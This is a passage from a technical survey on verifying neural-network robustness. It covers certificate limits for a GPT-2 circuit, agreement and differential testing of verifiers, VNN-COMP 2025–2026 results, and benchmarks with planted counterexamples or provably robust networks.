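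With so few bits, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again changes nothing. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 can represent. The sum of the same three numbers is therefore 256 or 258, depending on which addition comes first. In the 32-bit format, both orders give 258.

Somani therefore merged the layers in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the two models in 32-bit arithmetic. He set limits on the largest difference between their values, the overall relative difference, how often they predict the same next token, and the change in prediction loss. The procedure converts a model to exact fractions only if it meets every limit, and otherwise stops.

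The number format matters for this kind of test because, in BF16, limits loose enough to accept a correct merge might also have let a small mistake through. Even after the test, the certificates cover only the exact fractions, not the rounded arithmetic of the program that runs the model.

### Where the certificates stop

The certified radius of 0.01515 applies to a perturbation that enters after the MLP and the attention head have processed an unchanged prompt, so it does not measure input robustness. The certificates do not cover small changes to the token embeddings, which would pass through the LeakyReLUs and could switch their branches. They also do not cover replacing one word with another, unless the new prompt is also on the list, in which case the equivalence property applies.

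Zhang and colleagues perturb the token vectors right after the embedding, in an ordinary GPT-2 small with learned attention. In one test, they check whether the most-attended token of each of two heads stays the same under perturbation. For the two heads that attend to repeated names, they could certify this on only 1 of 60 prompts at ε = 0.0005. For another pair, they certified it on all 60 prompts at ε = 0.001 and on 54 at ε = 0.002. These values of ε apply to a different vector, so they aren't directly comparable with Somani's 0.01. The results suggest that robustness to early perturbations varies greatly between circuits. The quote circuit's robustness to them is unknown.

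The certificates also concern a circuit that Somani built, and he says explicitly that they do not verify the unmodified model. They do not cover the whole modified model either, because the circuit sets the contributions of the other heads and MLPs to zero. In normal use, those contributions reach the final vector and could change the answer. The full model might also prefer a third token to both quote marks, which comparing only the two marks' scores cannot detect.

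A stronger result would show that the circuit agrees with the model it came from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents algorithms that search for circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Somani's equivalence result instead compares the circuit with a reference program on a finite list of inputs.

The circuit may fail on inputs outside that list, and Somani keeps one solver-generated counterexample as a reminder. In another of his experiments, a simple program matched a quote-tracking circuit on every example in a dataset, but a solver then found a three-token input on which they differed (an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark). The program output a double quote, while the circuit output a single one. The program's output seems more sensible, so the counterexample exposed odd behaviour in the circuit as well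 as a gap in the explanation.

An input can also fall outside a certificate's declared domain because of its length. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines how to close nested lists in Python by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens. On longer lists the average shrinks, and the model outputs the wrong closing bracket. A certificate for a fixed set of short lists could have been correct without revealing this failure.

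## Agreement tests: what it shows when two formulations give the same answer

As long as no neuron changes branch, folding and the monolithic formulation must mathematically give the same margin, but the programs that compute it can contain mistakes. An agreement test runs both programs on the same case and compares the results, as Somani did for eight prompts. When the results match, the strength of the evidence depends on what the tester compared and how much code the programs share.

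### What to compare

The monolithic system normally encodes the search for a counterexample. For an agreement test, the tester removes the negated property and sets the perturbation to a chosen value η. The system then has exactly one solution, whose margin should equal the folded margin m + c·η. A solver can also minimise the margin over the whole perturbation box, which should give m − ε‖c‖₁.

The table shows the results for the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), along with results from two faulty folding programs. One treats the second neuron as inactive, and the other mixes up the two coordinates of the perturbation.

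| Result | Full formulation | Neuron treated as inactive | Coordinates mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict for ε = 0.2 | robust | robust | robust |
| Margin at the unperturbed input | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Lowest margin for ε = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Margin as a function of η | 1 + 2η₂ | 1.5 + η₁ + η₂ | 1 + 2η₁ |

Comparing verdicts is the weakest test, because a verdict depends only on whether the lowest margin is positive. It would never detect either mistake here, because folding applies only up to ε = 0.25, where the second neuron reaches its threshold, and all three versions certify the network below that radius. Comparing margins at the unperturbed input detects the wrongly inactive neuron, since the margins differ (1.5 and 1), but it doesn't detect the mixed-up coordinates.

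The lowest margin depends on the whole box, but it is a single number. For ε = 0.2, a faulty margin of 0.8 + η₂ would also have a minimum of 0.6. Testing a second value of ε rules out this coincidence, because the two minimums determine m and the sum of the absolute coefficients. That sum does not depend on which coefficient belongs to which coordinate, so the mixed-up program passes at every ε.

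The strongest test compares the constant and every coefficient, and if they all match, the two margins are equal for every perturbation that keeps the same branches. When a program outputs only numbers, the tester can get the same guarantee by comparing outputs at d + 1 affinely independent points, where d is the number of coordinates in the perturbation. For two coordinates, this means three points that don't lie on one line. With fewer points, infinitely many other affine functions fit the same values. At η = (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the full formulation gives 1, 1 and 1.2, while the mixed-up program gives 1, 1.2 and 1. The final vector in Somani's circuit has 768 coordinates, so this method would need 769 points.

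Agreement at one random point is already strong evidence, though. Two different affine functions can agree only on a flat set with fewer dimensions, such as a line in the plane, and a random point almost never falls on it. The margins 1 + 2η₂ and 1 + 2η₁ agree only where η₁ = η₂, but that line contains the unperturbed input, the point a tester is most likely to try.

Even matching coefficients show agreement for only one combination of active and inactive neurons. Both neurons are active at (1, 0.5), so no test near that input runs the folding program's code for inactive neurons. A test at an input such as (0.7, 0.8), where the second neuron is inactive, would run it. The tester must fold again at the new input, because the formula from (1, 0.5) doesn't apply there and would produce a mismatch even if the code were correct.

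### Mistakes that both programs share

Both programs often get the network's weights from the same exporter, a program that saves the trained network in a format the verifiers can read. Suppose the exporter makes the sign error from the earlier encoder example, so that the second neuron receives x₂ − x₁. Both programs then report a margin of 1.5 instead of 1 at (1, 0.5), and both give the formula 1.5 + η₁ + η₂.

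Only a comparison with the running network can catch this mistake. It has to compare scores, because the first class wins with or without the error, and it has to use an input where the error changes the scores. At (0.5, 0.5) the scores match, because the second neuron receives zero whichever signs its weights have.

Somani separately compared the exact encoding's scores with those computed by PyTorch, the software that runs the model, and they differed by at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. He had already tested the merging of the normalisation layers, which changed no score by more than 6.58 × 10⁻⁵. These tests need a tolerance because the running model rounds, so a small enough mistake could pass. Comparing two exact encodings needs no tolerance, so it would reveal even a tiny difference.

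Two programs can also reflect the same misunderstanding, especially if the same person wrote both. If the reference program for the quotation task contained the wrong rule, both encodings could agree perfectly and still verify the wrong property.

### How much eight agreements prove

If two programs disagree on a fraction p of all cases, the probability that they agree on eight randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.31. Eight agreements therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only disagreement rates above about 31%. Even if Somani had drawn his eight prompts at random, the result would have been compatible with disagreement on nearly 400 of the 1,280 prompts.

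Excluding lower failure rates takes many more cases. The last column counts Somani's 494 seconds for each monolithic system.

| Random cases, all in agreement | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence | Building time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | above 31% | 1.1 hours |
| 59 | above 5% | 8.1 hours |
| 299 | above 1% | 41 hours |

This calculation assumes nothing about the kind of mistake the programs contain, but most coding errors are systematic and affect a large share of cases. A transposed matrix or a missing constant changes almost every score, so the first test would probably expose it. An error that affects only prompts with a double quote, which make up half of Somani's list, would go undetected in eight random prompts with a probability of 1 in 256. Each prompt also tests the same code many times, because its monolithic system contains thousands of branch constraints.

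Agreement tests are much less likely to find errors in rarely used code. If a mistake affects 1% of prompts, perhaps through one unusual token, a test on eight random prompts has a 92% chance of missing it.

The 31% figure does not apply to Somani's eight prompts, because the formula requires random draws and he chose the prompts as anchors. Their agreement therefore gives no confidence limit on the failure rate. Chosen cases may be unusually simple, or a programmer may have used them to debug the code until the two results matched. They can also be more informative than random ones if the tester picks them to cover rare situations, such as the longest prompt or a neuron whose input is exactly zero. Somani describes the comparison as a regression test, which checks that a new program still reproduces the results of an older one.

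### Comparing independent verifiers

Verifiers from different teams share less code than two encodings by one author do. Differential testing runs several programs on the same problem and checks for conflicting answers. Xie and Zhang (2022) used it in *DeepGalaxy* to test Marabou, ERAN (uses zonotopes and similar enclosures) and Neurify (combines intervals with linear relaxations).

Their program starts with a robustness query about an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, then repeatedly alters the network or the query, for example by adding noise to the weights, swapping two neurons or raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15. The test checks only whether the verifiers agree, so it doesn't matter if the altered network is useless for reading digits.

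Xie and Zhang found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of their bugs and fixed one, while the Marabou and Neurify bugs remained unconfirmed. Xie and Zhang also count crashes as bugs, so some of the five may be crashes rather than false answers.

DeepGalaxy attributes the error to the verifier whose answer differs from the others. This rule can identify the wrong verifier if the majority share a mistake. Verifiers can also differ without either being wrong, because an incomplete verifier such as ERAN may fail to prove a true property that Marabou proves.

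Running the network on the reported counterexample, as the annual competition does, settles a conflict more reliably. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recomputed the outputs from the counterexample inputs instead of using the outputs the tools listed, because some of those were missing or did not match the network's actual output.

Differential testing can expose a false certificate only when another verifier finds a counterexample. If every verifier misses the counterexample and returns "unsatisfiable", there is no disagreement to investigate.

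### Shrinking a disagreement

When two verifiers disagree about a network with thousands of neurons, it is hard to locate the mistake. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates the search for a smaller network on which the same two verifiers still disagree, a technique called delta debugging.

DelBugV first runs the original network on the reported counterexample to identify the faulty verifier. It then simplifies the network in small steps, keeping a step only if the conflict remains. One kind of step fixes every ReLU in a layer to the branch it takes at the counterexample and merges the resulting affine layers, as folding does. Another merges two neurons. These steps usually change the network's function, which is acceptable because the goal is to preserve the verifier's error.

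Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 conflicts from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. On average it removed 96.8% of the neurons. One network shrank from 9,326 neurons to 12, and the eleven aircraft collision-avoidance networks shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13. Six of the 13 reduced networks had only an input and an output layer, with no activation functions, so the error in those cases cannot come from how a verifier handles branches. That rules out much of the verifier's code.

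Shrinking can also replace one bug with another. After a simplification, the faulty verifier might give the right answer and the reference verifier a wrong one. The two would still disagree, but DelBugV would now be tracking a bug in the reference verifier. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each step changes the network only locally, and they suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree. Running the network on the new counterexample after each step would also reveal the switch. If the faulty verifier's bug is that it reports false counterexamples, no reference verifier is needed.

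### Rewriting a network without changing its function

A single verifier can also be compared with itself through metamorphic testing, which changes a problem in a way that has a known effect on the answer. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a program for the sine function, which should return the same value for x and π − x. The tester doesn't need to know that value. To test a verifier this way, one can rewrite the network without changing its function and run the same query again.

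Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built such a tool, called ReluSplitter. It relies on the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. For a neuron with input z, the tool chooses an offset τ within the neuron's range and replaces ReLU(z) with

ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ).

The inner expression always equals z, so the rewritten network computes the same function. But z − τ can be positive or negative, so the rewrite replaces a stable neuron with two unstable ones and a third that recombines their outputs.

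In the running example at ε = 0.45, the first neuron's input lies between 0.6 and 2.4. With τ = 1.5, both new neurons have inputs between −0.9 and 0.9, so the number of unstable neurons rises from one to three. The best linear bound on the margin falls from −0.1 to −0.35, although the true minimum is still 0.1. A complete verifier should still certify the network at ε = 0.45 and find a counterexample at ε = 0.55.

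Li and Nguyen rewrote the networks for 350 competition queries. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on all 350 queries, and Marabou and nnenum on the 197 with fully connected networks. No verifier gave opposite answers to the original and rewritten versions of a query. However, nnenum crashed on some rewritten networks. It could verify the original networks, and also control versions that had the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. This suggests a bug or an unhandled special case in nnenum.

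Timeouts weaken the evidence from an absence of contradictions, because they leave no answer to compare. Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 rewritten MNIST queries and α,β-CROWN on three, though both had solved all the originals. On the convolutional networks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out queries with a 20-minute limit, and only seven finished. Rewriting the queries therefore makes the test harder for a verifier but also leaves fewer answers to check.

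A mistake that affects both versions equally will also pass. For example, a verifier that reads the weights with the wrong sign will misread both the original and the rewritten network. ReluSplitter guarantees that the correct answer is the same for both networks, but it does not establish what that answer is. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could change the answer if the margin is extremely close to zero.

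Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition still used ReluSplitter to make old queries harder. Tests with known answers avoid the problem of shared mistakes. The known answer can come from a planted counterexample or from a network constructed to be robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) used robust networks and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

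### Proving equivalence instead of testing it

A theorem can establish that two formulations agree in every case, without sampling. One example concerns the Lipschitz constant of a network, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If L is an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant, with changes measured in Euclidean length, a margin of m certifies a radius of m/L.

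LipSDP, an established method, computes an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant with one large semidefinite program. Its main constraint is that a matrix M covering all the layers must be positive definite, meaning that vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. M contains the network's weights, a non-negative multiplier for each neuron and a number F. If the constraint holds, √(1/F) is a valid bound, so the solver chooses the multipliers to make F as large as possible.

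The matrix grows with the network, but elimination can break it into smaller pieces. For two variables,

au² + 2buv + cv² = a(u + bv/a)² + (c − b²/a)v².

The expression au² + 2buv + cv² is positive for all u and v that are not both zero exactly when a > 0 and c − b²/a > 0, so one condition on a 2 × 2 matrix becomes two conditions on single numbers. The same step works when a, b and c are blocks of a larger matrix, and it can be repeated layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) used it in *ECLipsE* for activations such as ReLU, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. Their *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends it to activations with other slopes, including LeakyReLU, and allows each neuron its own range of slopes.

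LipSDP's condition for the margin of the two-neuron network involves a 4 × 4 matrix. With both multipliers set to 1, elimination reduces it to a 2 × 2 matrix with ½ − F on the diagonal and F elsewhere. This smaller matrix is positive definite exactly when F is below ¼, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2. At (1, 0.5), that bound certifies a Euclidean radius of 1/2, which is the true radius.

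In their 2025 paper, Xu and Sivaranjani prove that, for given multipliers, slope ranges and F, the large matrix condition holds if and only if all the small ones do. The abstract makes a broader claim, describing the small problems as equivalent to the large semidefinite program. Xu and Sivaranjani do not prove that the two methods find the same bound, because LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together, while their algorithm chooses them one layer at a time. A separate theorem proves that the algorithm's bound is valid, but it can be looser than LipSDP's.

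Suppose, for example, that a network has two separate chains of neurons, each with two hidden layers. The output uses only the second chain. All the weights are 1, except that the first chain doubles its value between the hidden layers. At the first layer, the algorithm chooses multipliers that limit the largest possible effect on the next layer. The first chain determines that limit, so a range of multipliers for the second chain is equally good. The final bound can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on which multiplier the solver picks. Choosing all the multipliers together gives the true value, 1.

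The experiments are consistent with this. On random networks small enough for LipSDP to finish, the 2024 algorithm gave somewhat looser bounds. The most accurate version of the 2025 algorithm did about as well as LipSDP, but it also uses information about the region around the input, which LipSDP does not, so this result doesn't show that multipliers can be chosen layer by layer without loosening the bounds.

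The theorem also cannot guarantee that a program implements the formulas correctly. For LeakyReLU with slope γ for negative inputs, the 2025 paper defines two constants that should equal γ and (γ + 1)/2, but prints them as (γ + 1)/2 and (1 + γ²)/2. The main theorems use the slopes directly, so the error doesn't affect them, but a programmer who copied the printed constants would get a wrong constraint. Numerical solvers can also fail, so Xu and Sivaranjani check whether each solver result satisfies the required matrix condition, and switch to a simpler method for that layer if it doesn't.

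## Controlled comparisons: competitions and tests with known answers

Research teams usually choose their own networks, time limits and computers when they test a verifier, so their published results are hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run tools from different teams under common conditions every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on the main track's 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them.

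### Rules and scoring

Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related queries form a benchmark. Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, and the participating teams vote on them. The main track in 2026 consisted of the 24 benchmarks that received votes from at least half the teams. Six others, with 245 queries, formed an extended track. Each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor.

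A correct answer earns 10 points, a missing one earns none and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 queries about control systems the same weight as one with 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers.

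The penalty is limited in two ways. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so a tool can lose at most the points it earned on that benchmark. A false proof also earns 10 points if no tool finds a counterexample.

### The 2026 ranking

The table gives the main-track results. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
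| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| N2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
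| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 main-track benchmarks. It scored 1,566.9 points and solved 2,575 queries, while NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points and 2,437 queries. In both years the organisers noted that the best tools combine linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

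Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, uses the same approach. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 92% of the queries, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that serves as a baseline for the other entries. It runs a PGD attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits a query into cases. It still solved 46% of the queries. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly helped with proofs. Some of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

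The last column of the table uses Ladner and colleagues' total, which includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool reported. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on the sentence classifiers, where it also solved 963 queries. If it had left those 86 queries unanswered, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

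The overall score also favors verifiers that enter more benchmarks. NNV ranked above Bright because it entered 19 benchmarks and Bright entered only 11, even though NNV averaged 61 points per benchmark and Bright averaged 91. Someone choosing a verifier for an ordinary ReLU classifier might therefore do better with Bright.

Teams can also propose benchmarks that suit their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, but this did not decide the result, because α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all of the other 17 and lost points only on three of its team's seven. Tuning is harder to rule out as an advantage. NNV's developers, for example, choose its methods separately for each benchmark, so users with a new kind of network may get weaker results than its ranking would lead them to expect.

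### When opposite answers both earn points

In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, first requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and then allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. α,β-CROWN won both times, but some results on individual benchmarks changed completely.

| Benchmark and tool | Exact check | Check with tolerance |
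|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, NNV | 190 proofs | 171 proofs, 19 wrong answers |
| SoundnessBench, CORA | 18 proofs | 18 wrong answers |
| SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT | 12 proofs, 30 counterexamples | 12 wrong answers, 30 counterexamples |
| Sentence classifiers, SobolBox | 795 proofs, 21 wrong answers | 413 proofs, 403 wrong answers |

NNV scored highest on CIFAR-100 under the exact check and zero under the other. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to all 50 queries under both checks. The exact check therefore gave CORA points for "proving" 18 properties that α,β-CROWN had refuted. SobolBox's false proofs are less surprising because it estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as unsound.

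For 2026 the organisers fixed one software environment for checking counterexamples. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore earn full points for opposite answers to the same query. This happened on at least one query in a 50-query cruise control benchmark, where α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51.

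### Network size and the choice of queries

The competition's networks have up to 138 million parameters, but a parameter count says little about how hard a network is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
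| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |

The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters, but many of them are zero. Only two of its inputs vary, so input splitting is practical. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their queries. All 3,072 of their inputs can vary, and attention adds products and softmax to the calculation.

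Success rates also depend on which queries the proposers kept. For CIFAR-100 they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, and SuperSimple then proved nothing on that benchmark. For another benchmark, on six networks trained for certification, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it solved 95%. He then drew 60 of them with a deliberate bias towards slow ones, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, where the average limit was 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these 60.

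The vision-transformer benchmark excludes queries that were easy to prove and queries for which PGD found a counterexample. Few or no queries with counterexamples remain, so false proofs are likely to go unnoticed. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou returned a proof for every query in this benchmark in 2023, and the result later turned out to be unsound.

In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, so its perfect result here deserves an independent check. No other tool found a counterexample, but that does not confirm the proofs. Scores are relative to the best tool, so ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5, whether or not the proofs are correct.

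### Logic formulas as networks

Tests with known answers can expose a false proof even when no tool finds a counterexample. One such test, SAT ReLU, was part of both competitions. It uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, generated with 2 to 100 variables and each turned into a network with one hidden layer.

The network has one input per variable and two outputs. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is positive whenever any input is not 0 or 1, which rules out the fractional inputs that left a gap in the original NP-completeness proof. The query is to find inputs for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Such inputs exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

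In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 100 queries. NNV and N2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable cases. Those cases are harder because a proof has to exclude every assignment. PyRAT proved 39 of them, up from 9 in 2025. CORA, which had a perfect result in 2025, had one answer marked wrong, and SuperSimple had 14 marked wrong.

A perfect score here is good evidence that a verifier handles ReLU branches correctly on small networks. It doesn't measure how the verifier handles convolutions, pooling or smooth activations, because these networks contain none.

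### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench, the set of 26 networks with planted counterexamples, covers more kinds of network. Its two training goals, errors at the planted points and correct answers around them, pull against each other. For the first goal, Zhou and colleagues give a chosen wrong class a small lead over the correct one at each planted point. If f and g are the scores of the correct and the wrong class at that point, the penalty is

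max(0, f − g + 0.01).

It disappears once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training does not push the lead higher, which would make the planted point easier for attacks to find. For the second goal, a program repeatedly attacks the network during training, and the network learns to resist the perturbations found in the last 300 rounds.

Both techniques were needed to keep most of the planted counterexamples hidden in the tests. With only the latest perturbation instead of the last 300, none stayed hidden. Without the small-lead penalty, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

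The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary queries without planted counterexamples, so a developer cannot assume that every query is false. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per query. The table shows how many of the 206 queries with planted counterexamples each verifier falsely certified.

| Networks | Planted | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Marabou (2023) |
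|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with average pooling | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| One with tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All others | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlap. For networks that broke this assumption, it gave wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool uses the Gurobi solver, but they have not found the exact cause.

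The shared bug also makes agreement between tools weaker evidence in the competition. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different teams, but on the average-pooling networks both could have produced false proofs of the same result.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none of the planted queries. This is only weak evidence that they are sound, because a verifier can't give a false proof for a kind of network on which it proves nothing. Neither supports the vision transformers, and neither proved any of the ordinary queries about average-pooling or tanh networks. The only verifiers that proved anything about these three kinds of network were the ones that gave false proofs.

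To measure how sensitive the benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the perturbation set and the bounds on hidden neurons. On four convolutional networks, the verifiers certified a planted query only after shrinkage of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Another bug discarded random subproblems during branch and bound, and the benchmark detected it only when at least 38% were missing. Smaller bugs went unnoticed, although they would also make a verifier unsound. The planted points lie within 2% of the edge of the perturbation box, so even slight shrinkage excludes them, but the verifiers presumably still ran out of time on the rest of the box.

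Better attacks can also make the test less useful, because a verifier that finds the planted counterexample never attempts a proof. In the original experiments, the verifiers missed most of the planted counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found all 50 in a version of the benchmark. The 2026 version had 60 queries about two new networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers and eight of NeuralSAT's as wrong.

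### Networks that are robust by construction

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* takes the opposite approach and uses queries whose correct answer is "robust". Its test suite, VeriStress-GT, builds networks in nine ways, each designed to make a simple proof hard for a verifier to find.

One construction uses pairs of opposed neurons. For an input t between −1 and 1, let the two neurons receive 0.2 + t and 0.2 − t. The predicted class's score is the larger of their ReLU outputs, and the competing score is always zero. The two inputs add up to 0.4, so the larger is at least 0.2 and the predicted class always wins. But each neuron's input can range from −0.8 to 1.2, so each is unstable on its own. A verifier that bounds them separately allows both outputs to be zero, which would tie the two classes.

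Another construction passes each input x through the expression

c + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals c whenever x lies between a and b. If the perturbation set stays within these limits, everything after this step receives constant values. The rest of the network can be as large and complicated as the tester likes without affecting robustness.

The experiments used 225 such queries, each with a 600-second limit. The table gives the number of correct answers, and a dash means the verifier does not support the network.

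| Construction | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed neurons | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| ε just below the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Lowest margin at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Constant values fed to a large network | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
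| Layers that shrink perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention (two constructions) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | – | – |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

No verifier was best on every test. PyRAT solved every query with opposed neurons, while NeuralSAT did best on queries just below the exact radius. The total for nnenum is low in large part because it cannot read some of the networks, so the total depends on which networks a verifier supports as well as how well it verifies them.

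All these runs used 32 processor cores and no graphics processors, which the leading competition tools rely on. On two older sets of queries run on the same server, PyRAT solved the most about fully connected MNIST networks (47 of 90, compared with 41 for α,β-CROWN), and Marabou solved the most about convolutional networks (20 of 30, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN). α,β-CROWN's lead in the competition may therefore depend partly on the hardware.

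The experiments also help explain why some queries time out. One measure estimates how many inputs have a real influence on the margin. If the margin's slopes are c₁, c₂ and so on, the measure is

(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …).

This number equals 1 when only one input matters, as in the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), and r when r inputs matter equally. When it was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. It exceeded 1,000 on seven of the convolutional queries that at most two verifiers could certify.

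The labels in VeriStress-GT are not equally certain. For the polynomial networks, the program searches the perturbation box from 50 random starting points for a point where the margin is zero, and keeps the query if it finds none. Like a failed attack, a failed search does not prove that the network is robust. The exact-radius queries depend on a mixed-integer solver, so a numerical error could produce a wrong label. The opposed-neuron networks have a short algebraic proof that does not rely on a solver.

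Robust queries can show that a verifier is too weak or that it reports false counterexamples. Several verifiers reported false counterexamples when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius, often because of numerical tolerances. But these queries cannot expose false proofs, because a program that always answers "robust" would get every one right.

The team therefore also ran tests with ε slightly above the exact radius. These revealed false proofs from a popular verifier, which the paper does not name. The verifier mishandled properties joined by "or", the form a robustness query takes when there are several competing classes. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The two-neuron network, whose true radius is 0.5, allows the same pair of tests, for instance at ε = 0.4995 and ε = 0.5005.

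## Machine-checked proofs and the gap to floating-point execution

Tests with known answers can expose a faulty verifier, but they cannot show that its answer to a new query is right. To show that, the verifier can output a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer, and a separate program, the proof checker, can check each step. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because the verifier has already done most of the searching. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that their checker has 800 lines of code, while the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000.

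### A complete proof for the two-neuron network

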